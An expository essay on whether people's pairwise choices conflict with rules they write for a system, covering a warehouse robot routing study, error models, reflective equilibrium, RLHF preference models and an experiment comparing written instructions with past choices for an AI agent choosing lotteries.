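# Whether people's pairwise choices follow the rules they write for a system

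## What it means for a rule and a choice to conflict

People can tell a machine how to act for them by writing rules or by picking the better of two things it might do. Suppose a warehouse supervisor is setting up a robot that carries parts from the loading dock to the assembly line. She writes the rule "never drive through the break area" because people eat there. Later, the setup software shows her two routes on a map. One goes around the break area and takes four minutes, and the other cuts across a corner of it and takes two and a half. She picks the faster route, so she has now given the robot two conflicting instructions.

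Her sentence about the break area is a stated rule, an instruction or principle that a person writes or endorses to govern what a system does across many situations. Her pick is a pairwise choice, the selection of the better of two concrete options. Her revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants based on her choices rather than what she says. Here, she seems to value ninety seconds more than a corner of the break area. Her pick is also a rule-breaking choice, because she chose an option that violates her own rule when the other option complied with it.

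The word "never" makes her rule a hard constraint, which no benefit may override. A softer reading gives the rule a penalty weight, the amount of benefit that justifies breaking it once. The example simplifies a study, *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019), which expressed this weight as the time saving for which a person would accept a violation.

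Developers use both people's choices and written rules to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like those ranked higher. The developer can also write principles in a document called a specification, constitution or model spec, and train the model to follow them.

### Five explanations of a rule-breaking choice

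The supervisor's choice could conflict with her rule for at least five reasons. We can't conclude that the choice, rather than the rule, reflects what she really wants until we know why they conflict.

She may simply have slipped. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, lists ways a person can make an error when choosing: they might misread the problem, misremember the information, combine it wrongly, forget what they had decided or press the wrong key. The test is to show her the same comparison again later, with other comparisons in between. A person's repeat consistency is how often they give the same answer the second time. In studies of moral choices by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, participants changed their answers to controversial scenarios around 10–18% of the time on average,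 and more often when the decision was difficult. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study in which over 400 people compared hypothetical kidney patients, reports a rate of around 6–20%. If slips fully explain the conflict, they should also happen in both directions, so that she sometimes sends the robot the long way round when she wanted the short cut. Once she saw what she had done, she would correct the choice and keep the rule.

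A user may also break her own rule because she didn't know how much it would slow the robot when she wrote it. Wilde and colleagues designed their system with the suspicion that users might be "oblivious" to how much delay their traffic rules cause. If so, she should break the rule more often when doing so saves more time. For example, she would keep the robot out of the break area when crossing it saves five seconds, but let it cross when that saves two minutes. An experimenter can test this by showing half of the participants the delay each rule causes while they are still writing. If the conflict comes from not knowing the delay, that half will write weaker rules and break them less often.

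A rule that lacks an exception can lead to similar conflicts, but they follow a different pattern. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and ends up with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if it had come up. The supervisor may likewise have pictured the break area full of people at noon, not empty at three in the morning. Her rule-breaking choices would then cluster in cases where the area is empty, whatever the time saved. To test this, one can hold the saving at ninety seconds and vary only whether anyone is sitting there. If that changes her choice and the size of the saving hardly matters, the rule lacked an exception. Once she has written the exception down, the amended rule is worth testing on new comparisons, because an excuse she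 made up afterwards will probably fit the old choices better than the new ones.

Sometimes a choice appears to conflict with a rule only because of how the experimenter scores the rule. Someone who writes "never drive through the break area" may mean "keep out unless there is a good reason", and an experimenter who treats the sentence as absolute will count violations that the writer would not recognise. Wilde and colleagues told their participants that the rules were "meant to guide the robot's behavior", yet their software initially assumed that the robot was not allowed to break any of them. Choices alone cannot show whether a person meant the rule as a guide or did not know how much the robot would save by breaking it, because in both cases violations become more common as the saving grows. To find out, the experimenter has to ask, before the person sees any routes, whether any saving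 would be large enough to let the robot cross. A person who meant the rule as a guide will say yes and may even name a figure. One who meant "never" will say no, and has changed her mind if she later chooses a route that breaks the rule.

The most awkward possibility is that she had no settled preference about break areas and minutes until the software prompted her for one. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews about two decades of experiments and concludes that people often form a preference while answering, so how they are asked affects it. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. The main evidence is that people rank the same two options differently when asked formally equivalent questions. In one study in a Las Vegas casino, gamblers compared a fairly safe bet (an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, otherwise a loss of 24) with a long shot (a 2 in 12 chance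 of winning 79 chips, otherwise a loss of 5). They chose the two about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

A second experiment that Slovic describes is closer to the supervisor's problem, because it sets a serious value against a cost. Respondents compared two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Each person's number implies which programme they should have chosen, and only 4% of these inferred choices favoured the one that saved more lives. The proposed explanation is that people give more weight to the more important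 attribute when they choose than when they adjust a number to make two options equal.

This matters for penalty weights because an experimenter can either infer the supervisor's weight from her choices between routes or ask her how many minutes saved would make the two routes equally good. If the two methods give very different weights, the weight depends at least partly on how the question is asked. Reversals are persistent, but Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated them in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to give one consistent answer, though it remains unclear whether they discovered what they had wanted all along or just settled on an answer that stopped the losses.

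The answer format can also produce a rule-breaking choice. A forced choice is a comparison that offers no option to call the two equal, decline, or answer "it depends". A supervisor who is indifferent between the routes must still click on one, and if she clicks at random she will break her rule half the time. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had people adopt principles for choosing between lotteries and then watched them choose. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot identify indifference. An "equal" button would help, but it would not eliminate reversals. The economists Grether and Plott, who set out to discredit the research on reversals, allowed participants to express indifference and still found plenty of them.

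### Two measures and their baselines

Conflict can be measured as the share of choices that break the rule. This share should be calculated only over comparisons in which one option complies with the rule and the other violates it, because a person choosing between two options that both violate the rule cannot follow it. Even then, the share is hard to interpret, since people will sometimes choose the violating option by mistake.

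The following example is invented. A person answers a set of comparisons twice and gives a different answer the second time in 15% of them. Suppose that she has a fixed preference in every comparison and that each answer independently comes out wrong with probability *e*, which is a simple case of the model that Birnbaum sets out. Her two answers differ if the first is wrong and the second right, with probability *e*(1 − *e*), or if the first is right and the second wrong, which is equally likely. So

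2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.15

and *e* is about 0.08. (The equation has another solution near 0.92, but the model requires *e* to be below one half.) Now let her face ten comparisons that test her rule, and suppose that she truly prefers to keep it in all ten. She will still pick the violating option at least once about 57% of the time. She will pick it three or more times only about 4% of the time.

We therefore learn almost nothing about this person from one rule-breaking choice in ten, but slips would be an unlikely explanation for three. A group needs a higher standard, because about four in a hundred people like her would reach three violations by slips alone. The result is also quite sensitive to the flip rate. If she changed 6% of her repeated answers, the low end of the range in the kidney study, she would make three or more slips in ten choices about 0.3% of the time. At 20%, the high end,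 this would happen about 9% of the time.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful. Birnbaum stresses that error rates can differ from one question to the next, and Boerstler and colleagues found that difficult decisions are less stable, which suggests that error rates are higher on harder questions. Comparisons that set a rule against a real benefit are likely to be among the hard ones, so a flip rate that includes easy questions will underestimate how often people slip in these comparisons. It is better to measure the flip rate by repeating the comparisons that test the rule.

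The other doubtful assumption is that her preference stays the same. Birnbaum cites people who reversed their answers to all twenty of twenty problems between one block of trials and another, which is far too regular to be carelessness. He proposes repeating each problem within a block as well. Different answers to the same problem within a block then count as error, and a consistent switch between blocks counts as a change in preference.

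Besides noise, the other baseline for the share of rule-breaking choices is how often people who never adopted the rule choose the violating option. A rule can look well kept because the compliant route is usually faster, in which case people without the rule will take that route just as often. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who had adopted a principle violated it at similar rates to people who had declined it.

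The second measure is the match rate, the share of a person's new choices that a system correctly predicts from the rules or the earlier choices it was given. Since either can serve as the input, the match rate can be used to compare them. With two options, guessing already scores 50%, and the appropriate baseline is usually higher because some options appeal to nearly everyone. Ellis and Huang had an AI agent predict people's choices between lotteries. It matched 71% of a person's choices when given their written instructions and 74% when given a record of their earlier choices, but an agent with no information about the person matched 65%. The instructions therefore raised the match rate by only six percentage points, and the earlier choices by nine.

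In the invented example, even a system that knew the person's preferences perfectly would match only about 92% of her answers, because the other 8% are mistakes that go against her own preferences.

### Adjusting rules and cases to each other

If the supervisor's conflict survives all this and is more than noise, she could change either the rule or the choice. Philosophers have long held that neither has automatic priority. Nelson Goodman introduced the idea in 1955 in a discussion of logic, as Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* recounts. He argued that we justify particular inferences by showing that they follow the rules of logic, and justify those rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. John Rawls applied the method to moral philosophy and named it reflective equilibrium. A person using it adjusts general principles and judgements about cases until they agree.

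According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls admitted only considered judgements, which a person makes while reasonably well informed, neither frightened nor upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The supervisor's rule and her choice could both fail this standard. She was poorly informed when she wrote the rule if she did not know what would be lost by following it, and her choice of route is suspect if the company pays her a bonus for fast deliveries. Rawls also allowed people to discard judgements they make with hesitation. Critics reply that this may further distort a person's moral outlook. The same worry applies to experiments. If unstable answers come mostly from difficult comparisons, a researcher who drops them also drops the cases where the rule most needed testing.

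Considered judgements remain open to revision too. Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points". In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to the judgements they started with and adjusts those judgements only slightly. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, they also weigh rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and may end up with quite different views.

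Experiments come closest to the narrow version when they include a reconciliation stage, which shows people a conflict between their rule and their choices and lets them change either, both or neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck use such a stage to define a mistake as a violation that the person would not maintain after understanding the full implications of the principle and the choice. The definition deliberately does not specify how the mistake came about, so it does not by itself distinguish a slip from the other explanations. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that tried to establish whether people break such principles by mistake or on purpose.

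If people construct their preferences while answering questions, the method is harder to apply, though perhaps also more necessary. The reconciliation stage is one more question, so it can also help construct those preferences. Slovic quotes a proposal he made with two colleagues that survey designers should accept this and work as "architects" who help build a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover an existing one. That seems right as advice, but it gives the designer a good deal of influence over the result. If the supervisor had seen the night-time route first, she might have settled on a different rule and been just as content with it. Taking her through the process once would not show whether this is so.

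## Traffic rules for a warehouse robot

The supervisor in the last section faced a simplified version of a task that Wilde and colleagues gave to 31 people. Each participant received a map of a simulated factory, adapted from a real one, with loading docks, storage areas, an assembly line, busy walkways and places where people worked or took their breaks. The participant drew traffic rules on the map for a robot that had to carry materials between these places.

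Participants could draw roads, avoid zones and speed-limit zones. A road encourages the robot to drive along it in one direction and discourages it from driving the other way. An avoid zone marks a patch of floor where the participant would rather not have robots, and in a speed-limit zone the robot must drive at half its top speed. The researchers asked participants to make sure the robot could still reach every marked area except the break rooms, and told them that it must never cross the assembly line. Otherwise, participants could draw as many rules as they liked. They each drew between 10 and 38, averaging 21.

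The software then showed each participant up to 20 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair were for the same delivery and appeared together on the map, with the time each would take and the rules each would break. When a delivery first came up, one of its two routes followed all the participant's rules. The next time that delivery came up, the software paired the route the participant had preferred with a new alternative. At the end of the session, which took about an hour, participants steered the robot across the map themselves and could keep or break their own rules.

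### How a choice puts a number on a rule

*Assessing user specifications for robot task planning* (Blidaru, Smith and Kulić, 2018), an earlier study from the same research group, treated people's rules as hard constraints. Its software represented the floor as a grid of points joined by short steps, and deleted every step that touched a no-go zone or ran against the direction of a road. A robot that plans on such a grid cannot enter a no-go zone, however much time that would save. Wilde and colleagues kept the forbidden steps and added a penalty for using them.

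Number a participant's rules 1, 2 and so on. The cost of a route *P* is then

*C*(*P*) = *t*(*P*) + *w*₁*n*₁(*P*) + *w*₂*n*₂(*P*) + …

Here *t*(*P*) is the travel time in seconds, *n*₁(*P*) is the number of steps on the route that break rule 1, and *w*₁ is that rule's penalty weight in seconds per step. The model assumes that people always prefer the route with the lower cost. The software works out their weights from their choices, so they don't need to state them.

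Since the weight applies to each step, a route that clips the corner of a zone adds less weight than one that runs through the middle. Roads need a separate term because driving along one in the right direction adds a negative weight. The software keeps the size of this negative weight per step just below the time that the road's shortest step takes. Otherwise the robot could lower its total of time and weights indefinitely by driving in circles.

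The software starts with only a range for each penalty weight, from zero to the time needed to drive every step on the map once. No useful short cut could save that much time, so a rule with its penalty at that upper limit works like a hard constraint wherever a compliant route exists. The software plans the first route for each delivery with all penalties at their upper limits.

Each choice then narrows the range of possible weights. If a participant prefers route *P* to route *Q*, her weights must satisfy *C*(*P*) ≤ *C*(*Q*) under the model.

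Consider an invented example with a single avoid zone of weight *w*. On one delivery, the compliant route takes 100 seconds, and an alternative takes 70 seconds but includes two steps through the zone. The supervisor chooses the alternative, so 70 + 2*w* ≤ 100 and *w* is at most 15. On another delivery, the compliant route also takes 100 seconds, and the alternative takes 90 seconds with one step through the zone. She keeps the compliant route, so 100 ≤ 90 + *w* and *w* is at least 10. Her two choices imply that avoiding one step through the zone is worth between 10 and 15 seconds to her.

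The software can now predict her choices on deliveries she has never seen. It predicts that she will accept a one-step shortcut that saves 20 seconds and refuse one that saves 5. Her answers so far aren't enough to predict whether she would accept one that saves 12.

With several rules, a single choice may limit only a combination of their weights. Suppose a route saves 30 seconds by taking one step through a walkway and one through a storage area, and a participant refuses it. The software can infer that the two weights add up to at least 30, but not which place she objects to. Some participants ran into this problem. They explained that they had rejected routes that broke a major and a minor rule together, but would have accepted a route that broke only the minor one.

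To choose each pair, the software starts from the lowest weights that fit the participant's answers so far, which amount to the most lenient reading of their rules, and plans a new route under that reading. It does this for five randomly drawn deliveries and asks about the one where the new route would save the most time. Early pairs therefore tend to offer large savings, and the routes in later pairs look more alike.

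After 20 comparisons, many sets of weights usually still fit the person's choices. For the final rules, Wilde and colleagues used the highest weights that fit, so they relaxed a rule only as far as the choices required. In the invented example, the robot would use a weight of 15 and not take the short cut that saves 12 seconds.

### What the participants accepted

Thirty of the 31 participants preferred the alternative route at least once. On average, they accepted it in 44% of comparisons and turned down the fully compliant route at some point for 62% of the deliveries they saw. The researchers also divided the robot's travel time under each person's rules by its travel time with no rules. The average ratio fell from 1.81 with the rules people first drew to 1.55 with the revised rules, which removed about a third of the delay. The ratio also varied less between participants, with its standard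 deviation falling from 0.43 to 0.22, mainly because it fell most for those whose original rules had slowed the robot most.

The software left a rule at full strength unless a choice counted against it, and 20 comparisons are not many for someone with 21 rules. With more comparisons, the software might well have relaxed more rules, so the results don't show that people wanted to keep the other two thirds of the delay.

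The figure of 30 out of 31 is weaker evidence than it looks, because occasional slips would also produce a high figure. Someone who wants to keep all her rules but slips on 8% of her answers, as in the last section's invented example, would accept at least one alternative in 20 comparisons about 81% of the time. Slips on that scale could not produce the 44% acceptance rate, but that rate isn't the share of choices that broke a rule. Once someone accepts a rule-breaking route, it becomes the current favourite, so the next pair for that delivery may contain two rule-breaking routes. An alternative may also break no rule and simply use the roads less. The 62% is closer to the share of rule-breaking choices, because the route people turned down was the compliant one. It is still too high, since a delivery could come up several times and a single acceptance was enough to count.

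Both percentages also depend on how the software chose its pairs. It searched for the largest savings it could offer, and a random sample of the robot's ordinary deliveries would contain many smaller savings. So we can't tell from these percentages how often people would want the robot to break their rules in daily use.

For 4 of the 31 participants, no set of weights fitted all their answers. The same would be true of the invented supervisor if she refused a one-step short cut that saved 20 seconds, because her weight would then have to be both at least 20 and at most 15. Wilde and colleagues treat such contradictions as inaccurate feedback, and point out that people can also answer inaccurately without contradicting themselves. But a contradiction can also arise because the model doesn't fit the person's preferences. The supervisor might mind robots only at the end of the zone where people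 sit, which a single weight for the whole zone can't represent. Repeating comparisons would help to distinguish slips from a poor model, but the software always looked for a new route, so nobody answered the same comparison twice.

### Whether people misjudged their own rules

Wilde and colleagues conclude that users are unaware of how much their rules slow the robot, and so allow it to break them once they see the alternatives. As evidence, they report that people who drew more rules turned down the compliant route for a larger share of deliveries, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation was stronger among the 21 newcomers and disappeared among the ten participants who had used the system once before. The researchers infer that the returning users had learned how much rules slow the robot and drew them with more care.

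I doubt the correlation could bear that much weight, were it not for the other evidence — 

and that evidence is mixed. Someone with more rules has blocked more of the short routes, so the software has larger savings to offer her. This would produce a correlation even among people who knew the cost of every rule, provided they meant their rules to give way when the saving was large enough. Ten people are also too few to show that a correlation is absent. And the returning users accepted alternatives only slightly less often than the newcomers did, which is awkward for the researchers' explanation, because people who knew what their rules cost should have written rules they would stand by. Their revisions did save less time, though, so they may have avoided the most wasteful rules.

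The earlier study supports the explanation more directly. Blidaru and colleagues found that untrained users generally had difficulty writing efficient rules and could not correctly assess how well they had done. In the later study, participants rated how well they had specified the robot's behaviour on a ten-point scale after drawing the rules, after the comparisons and after steering. The average ratings stayed between 7.5 and 7.9. But participants whose rules gave the route planner more constraints tended to rate themselves lower after the comparisons (a rank correlation of −0.65), so at least some people seem to have found faults in their rules.

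A rival explanation, as the last section noted, is that people meant their rules only as a guide. The descriptions of the individual rules are consistent with this. They say that roads "encourage" and "discourage", and that robot traffic is "undesired" in an avoid zone. Only the description of the speed limit used the word "required". If the wording mattered, people should have been more willing to break their avoid zones than their speed limits to save the same amount of time. Wilde and colleagues don't report acceptance by type of rule, so this is untested.

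Of the 31 participants, 24 belonged to the engineering faculty at the University of Waterloo, and none had to share a workplace with the robot. Engineers looking at a map may care more about efficiency than people who work on the floor do. The researchers planned an online version to recruit people from industrial facilities.

Blidaru and colleagues explain that people restrict robots partly to make them predictable and to have them follow familiar conventions, such as keeping to the correct side of a road. Earlier research had linked both to greater trust in robots. The comparison screen showed the time saved in seconds and highlighted the rules that each route broke, but it gave no figure for the predictability lost. Wilde and colleagues measured this loss afterwards, using the entropy of the robot's movements, which is higher when more of its possible next steps are about equally attractive.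 As a fraction of the entropy with no rules, it rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91.

Almost half the participants said they wanted to change their rules during the comparisons. They couldn't, because the software only let them pick routes, and the algorithm turned their picks into new weights. People approved individual routes along the way, but the researchers describe no reconciliation stage in which anyone looked at the resulting weights and agreed to them. If the supervisor had learned that her avoid zone was now worth 15 seconds a step, she might have accepted the figure, redrawn the zone or added an exception for quiet hours. Some participants also complained about having to choose the "lesser of two evils" when both routes did something they disliked. *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (Wilde, 2020), a doctoral thesis that retells the study,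 suggests letting users edit their rules as they go.

The steering phase could have supplied better evidence than either the rules or the comparisons. If a participant drives through her own avoid zone without any software pointing out the short cut, she probably drew the zone too strictly or never meant it to be absolute. But neither the original article nor the thesis reports which routes people drove or how often they broke their own rules.

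### Mistakes and missing context

The software in the study treats every answer as exact. If the supervisor had clicked on the 70-second route by mistake, the software would have capped her weight at 15, and no later answer could have raised the cap. In the thesis, Wilde replaces this approach with a probabilistic model, in which a person's choice agrees with the cost formula only with some probability above one half.

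Suppose that probability is 92%, and the software starts with even odds that the supervisor's weight is above or below 15. When she picks the 70-second route, the software's estimated probability that her weight is below 15 rises to 92% instead of 100%. An equally reliable answer in the other direction would bring it back to 50%. Wilde tested the method on simulated users, and it worked well despite their errors.

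The probabilistic model works less well when a person's choices depend on something it leaves out. Wilde gives the example of an operator whose preferences differ between weekdays. Because the cost formula doesn't include the day of the week, her answers look erratic, and the model can accommodate them only by treating part of them as noise. A supervisor's answers would look just as erratic if she consistently made an exception for quiet hours but left it out of her rule. More comparisons will not add the exception as long as the software can only adjust the weights of the rules it already has.

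An error in a weight matters only if it changes what the robot does. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) therefore measures an error by its regret, which is the cost of the route the robot would choose under its estimated weights divided by the cost of the best route. Both costs are calculated with the person's true weights. The software then asks about the pair of routes for which a wrong guess would produce the highest regret. The paper also tests this method on simulated users. In the invented example, suppose the robot uses a weight of 15 when the supervisor's true weight is 10. Offered a one-step short cut that takes 88 seconds instead of 100, the robot calculates a cost of 88 + 15 = 103 and stays on the compliant route, which has a cost of 100. Under the supervisor's true weight, the short cut's cost is 88 + 10 = 98. The regret is 100/98,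 or about 1.02, so the error hardly matters.

Now suppose the zone is a walkway where a collision could kill someone, and her true weight is 10,000 seconds a step. She picks the 70-second route by mistake or without thinking about the danger, and the robot again settles on a weight of 15. It will then take that route, which has two steps across the walkway. Under her true weight, the route counts as 20,070 seconds against 100 for the compliant one, so the regret is now about 200.

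### Why safety rules should stay fixed

Wilde and colleagues intend their method for non-mandatory rules, and they give safety regulations as an example of mandatory ones. There are other reasons for this limit besides regulations being binding.

Comparing two routes is a poor way to judge the risk of a rare accident. A supervisor sees that a short cut across a walkway saves thirty seconds, and on almost any single trip nothing would go wrong. But the robot will repeat her choice on every delivery. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot has a one in 100,000 chance of hitting someone each time it crosses a walkway, and that it crosses 50 times a day. Over 250 working days, the chance of at least one collision is about 12%. The screen doesn't show her this risk, and she might well refuse the short cut if it did.

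When the software lowers a rule's weight after the supervisor's choice about one delivery, routes for other deliveries can change too, including in places she hasn't looked at. Wilde and colleagues call this passive learning. It is useful when the rule is a matter of convenience, because it saves her from answering questions about every delivery. With a safety rule, the robot may start crossing a walkway at a blind corner because she let it cross somewhere with a clear view. She is usually not the person who would be hit. Her choices show at most how she weighs the risk, and the people on the walkway haven't been asked.

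The two approaches from the Waterloo group can be combined. The software could delete the steps that break a safety rule, as Blidaru and colleagues did, and learn penalty weights only for the other rules. Someone would have to decide which rules are safety rules, and it seems best to do so before anyone sees how much time breaking each rule could save.

### Changing how people choose

The probabilistic model adapts the software to the way people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead looked for ways to make people choose as the software assumes they do.

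Any system that learns from choices needs such an assumption, called a preference model. Wilde's cost formula is one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worked with a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They taught participants these scores and then asked them to compare short stretches of driving. Under the partial return model, people prefer the stretch that earns more points. Under the regret model, they prefer the stretch that falls less far short of the best possible play. (Regret here measures the quality of the driver's decisions, not the error in a robot's estimate.)

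An invented example shows how the partial return and regret models can favour different paths. One path picks up a coin in three moves and ends one square further from the goal, for a score of −2. The other goes three squares straight towards the goal, for a score of −3. Partial return favours the path with the coin by one point. But that path leaves the vehicle four squares further from the goal than the other does, and it will lose four more points covering them. That makes it three points worse overall, so the regret model favours the direct path. Under both models, the larger the difference between two paths, the more likely people are to choose the better one. A system that assumes the wrong model will draw the wrong conclusions about what people want from the vehicle.

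The researchers tried three ways of changing people's choices. In the largest experiment, with about 40 people in each group, they showed one group each path's partial return on the screen and another group each path's regret. They did not tell anyone to use the number, yet choices in both groups moved significantly towards the corresponding model. In another experiment, groups of ten learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it, which also shifted choices towards the corresponding model. When participants had to apply the training to a new game with different scores, only the partial return group still differed significantly from untrained people. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the other group.

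The lightest intervention changed only the question, with nine people in each group. Some were asked "Which path do you prefer?", others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The wording about immediate outcomes shifted choices significantly towards partial return, while the wording about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did not significantly shift choices towards the model it was written for, but it did shift them towards the regret model. These smaller experiments had only nine or ten people in a group, so their results are best treated as preliminary.

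Choices that fit the assumed model usually helped the software learn a scoring system that led to good driving. But after people had trained to choose by partial return, their choices fit that model much better, and the software learned less from them than from the choices of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical weakness of the partial return model, which cannot always recover the true scores. They still conclude that all the training interventions improved learning, which this result contradicts.

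Whether such methods correct people's choices or merely make them match the model depends on where the values come from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they leave a person's underlying values alone and change only how she expresses them. This is plausible in their game, because they had taught everyone the scores beforehand, and a number calculated from those scores could help people apply them. But a warehouse supervisor has no official score for a step through the break area. To display a total for each route, the software would first have to assume a penalty for that step, say 15 seconds. She might then start picking the route with the lower total, and her choices would appear to confirm the 15 seconds. If the software had assumed 40, her choices might have appeared to confirm 40 instead. The experiments make this a serious worry, since the same kind of display moved one group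 towards partial return and another towards regret. If people agree better with a model after seeing its numbers, that is therefore no evidence that the model was right about them.

Asking a clearer question is easier to defend. People asked "Which path do you prefer?" have to guess whether to judge the points earned or the driver's decisions, and different guesses may explain some of the disagreement between people and the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of answer could complement each other. A system can learn from judgments of partial return (the points earned) that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from judgments of regret (the quality of the decisions) that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

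The warehouse study has a similar ambiguity. A participant who picks the faster route may mean that the robot can take it this once, while the software treats her answer as a standing permission. Asking "Which route should the robot take every time it makes this delivery?" would match how the software uses the answer, without suggesting how many seconds the break area is worth. The researchers could check whether the new wording clarified her choices or just steered them by showing her the resulting routes for deliveries she hasn't seen, with no totals on the screen, and asking whether she wants the robot to drive them.

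## Written instructions to an AI agent compared with past choices

The warehouse software used both a person's rules and her choices, so the study could not show how well the robot would have done with only the rules or only the choices. Ellis and Huang gave one AI agent a person's written instructions and another agent a record of the same person's past choices, then checked which agent came closer to what she chose next.

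Between February and April 2026, the researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The analysis covers 267 of the 296 people who finished. They left out six whose instructions were useless (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who pasted text into the instruction box and so might not have written it themselves.

### Gambles, instructions and a bonus

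Each participant first made 13 choices between lotteries. One choice was between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4, otherwise nothing. The gamble pays $3.20 on average, so someone who takes the certain $3 gives up an average of 20 cents to avoid the risk. The screen also showed a few statistics for each lottery, such as its average payment and its lowest prize.

She then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for her. She had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at all 13 of her choices. She then decided whether an agent acting for her should receive her instructions or her choices. Finally, she made 13 new choices herself. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and their match rates are based on these new choices.

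Everyone received $5 for finishing. For the bonus, the researchers drew one of four sets of answers to the new questions: those from the agent with the instructions, the agent with the past choices, whichever agent the participant had picked, or the participant herself. They then drew one of the 13 answers in that set and played out the chosen lottery for real money. One new question, for example, offered a 95% chance of $3 or a 91% chance of $4. If that answer was drawn and an agent had chosen the second lottery for her, she got $4 or nothing. Vague instructions or careless answers could therefore leave her with a lottery she didn't want.

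Participants earned nothing extra when an agent's answer matched theirs. Had the researchers paid for matches, participants could have made money by always choosing the safest lottery, a rule that is easy to write down and predict but may not be what they want. The researchers also didn't tell participants that the agents' answers would be compared with their new choices, because people might have tried to stay consistent with what they had written. One weakness of the scheme is that the first 13 choices affected the bonus only through an agent that read them, so participants had a reason to take care over those choices only if they believed the agent would learn from them.

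### A gap of three points

| What the prediction was based on | Match rate |
|---|---|
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Her instructions and her past choices | 72% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her past choices | 73% |
| Her past choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to her past choices | 75% |

The agent given the past choices scored about 3.3 percentage points higher than the agent given the written instructions. The difference is too consistent across people to be luck, but it amounts to less than half a question per person out of 13.

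Part of the gap came from easy questions, in which one lottery was better in every respect or paid far more on average. The agent with the past choices got 99% of these right, and the agent with the instructions got 95%. Rules written without exceptions could explain some of the extra errors. In one question, the first lottery gave an even chance of $15 or $11.50, and the second gave a 25% chance of $15.50 and a 75% chance of $2.50. Almost anyone would take the first, but an agent that has read "always go for the highest prize" may take the second because its top prize is 50 cents higher. "Highest" was one of the most common words in people's instructions.

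On the hard questions, where the averages were closer together and no obvious rule of thumb applied, the agents scored 69% and 67%. Ellis and Huang took most of these questions from research on stochastic choice, the tendency to answer the same question differently at different times. They didn't measure this tendency themselves, so it is unclear how many of the errors any agent could have avoided.

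The economic model in the last row of the table assumes that a prize of *x* dollars has a utility of

*u*(*x*) = (*x* + 0.01)^(1 − *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)

where *ρ* measures how much the person dislikes risk. (The extra cent keeps the formula usable when the prize is zero, and a separate formula covers *ρ* = 1.) A lottery's expected utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If one lottery's expected utility exceeds the other's by *D*, the person chooses it with probability

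1 / (1 + *e*^(−*μD*))

so a higher *μ* means that she makes fewer errors. Ellis and Huang estimated both numbers for each participant from her first 13 choices. For 70% of participants, *ρ* was between 0 and 1, and the medians in this group were 0.34 for *ρ* and 5.9 for *μ*. Someone with exactly these values would take the certain $3 over the 80% chance of $4 about 63% of the time.

This model, a formula with two adjustable parameters, matched, within the margin of error, how well the large language model agent predicted a person's gambles from the record of their past choices.

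### Why the instructions did worse

Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. They first checked the instructions against the 13 choices participants could see while writing. An agent using the instructions reproduced only 70% of those choices.

To test whether a short text can capture 13 choices between lotteries, the researchers gave Claude the same choices and guidance that participants had received and asked it to write the instructions. An agent using Claude's text reproduced 80% of the old choices and predicted 73% of the new ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 74% that an agent predicted using the choices themselves. A short text can therefore carry nearly all the useful information in the choices, but the texts people wrote left some of it out.

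One pattern in the choices shows why writing them down is hard. Besides the choice between a certain $3 and an 80% chance of $4, participants faced a choice between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. The second question is the first with both chances divided by four. According to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, someone who prefers the $3 in the first question should prefer it in the second too. If we set the utility of getting nothing at zero, her first choice implies

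*u*(3) > 0.8 *u*(4)

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 *u*(3) > 0.2 *u*(4)

Yet people often take the certain $3 and then the 20% chance of $4. Economists call this switch the common ratio effect.

Whether or not the switch is a mistake, it is hard to express in an instruction. A participant who switches in this way might write "I like to play it safe". An agent that reads this will probably take the 25% chance of $3, because it is the safer of the two, when she would have chosen the other option. To instruct the agent correctly, she would have to notice the pattern in her own answers and write something like "take certain money when you can, but if both options are long shots, go for the bigger prize".

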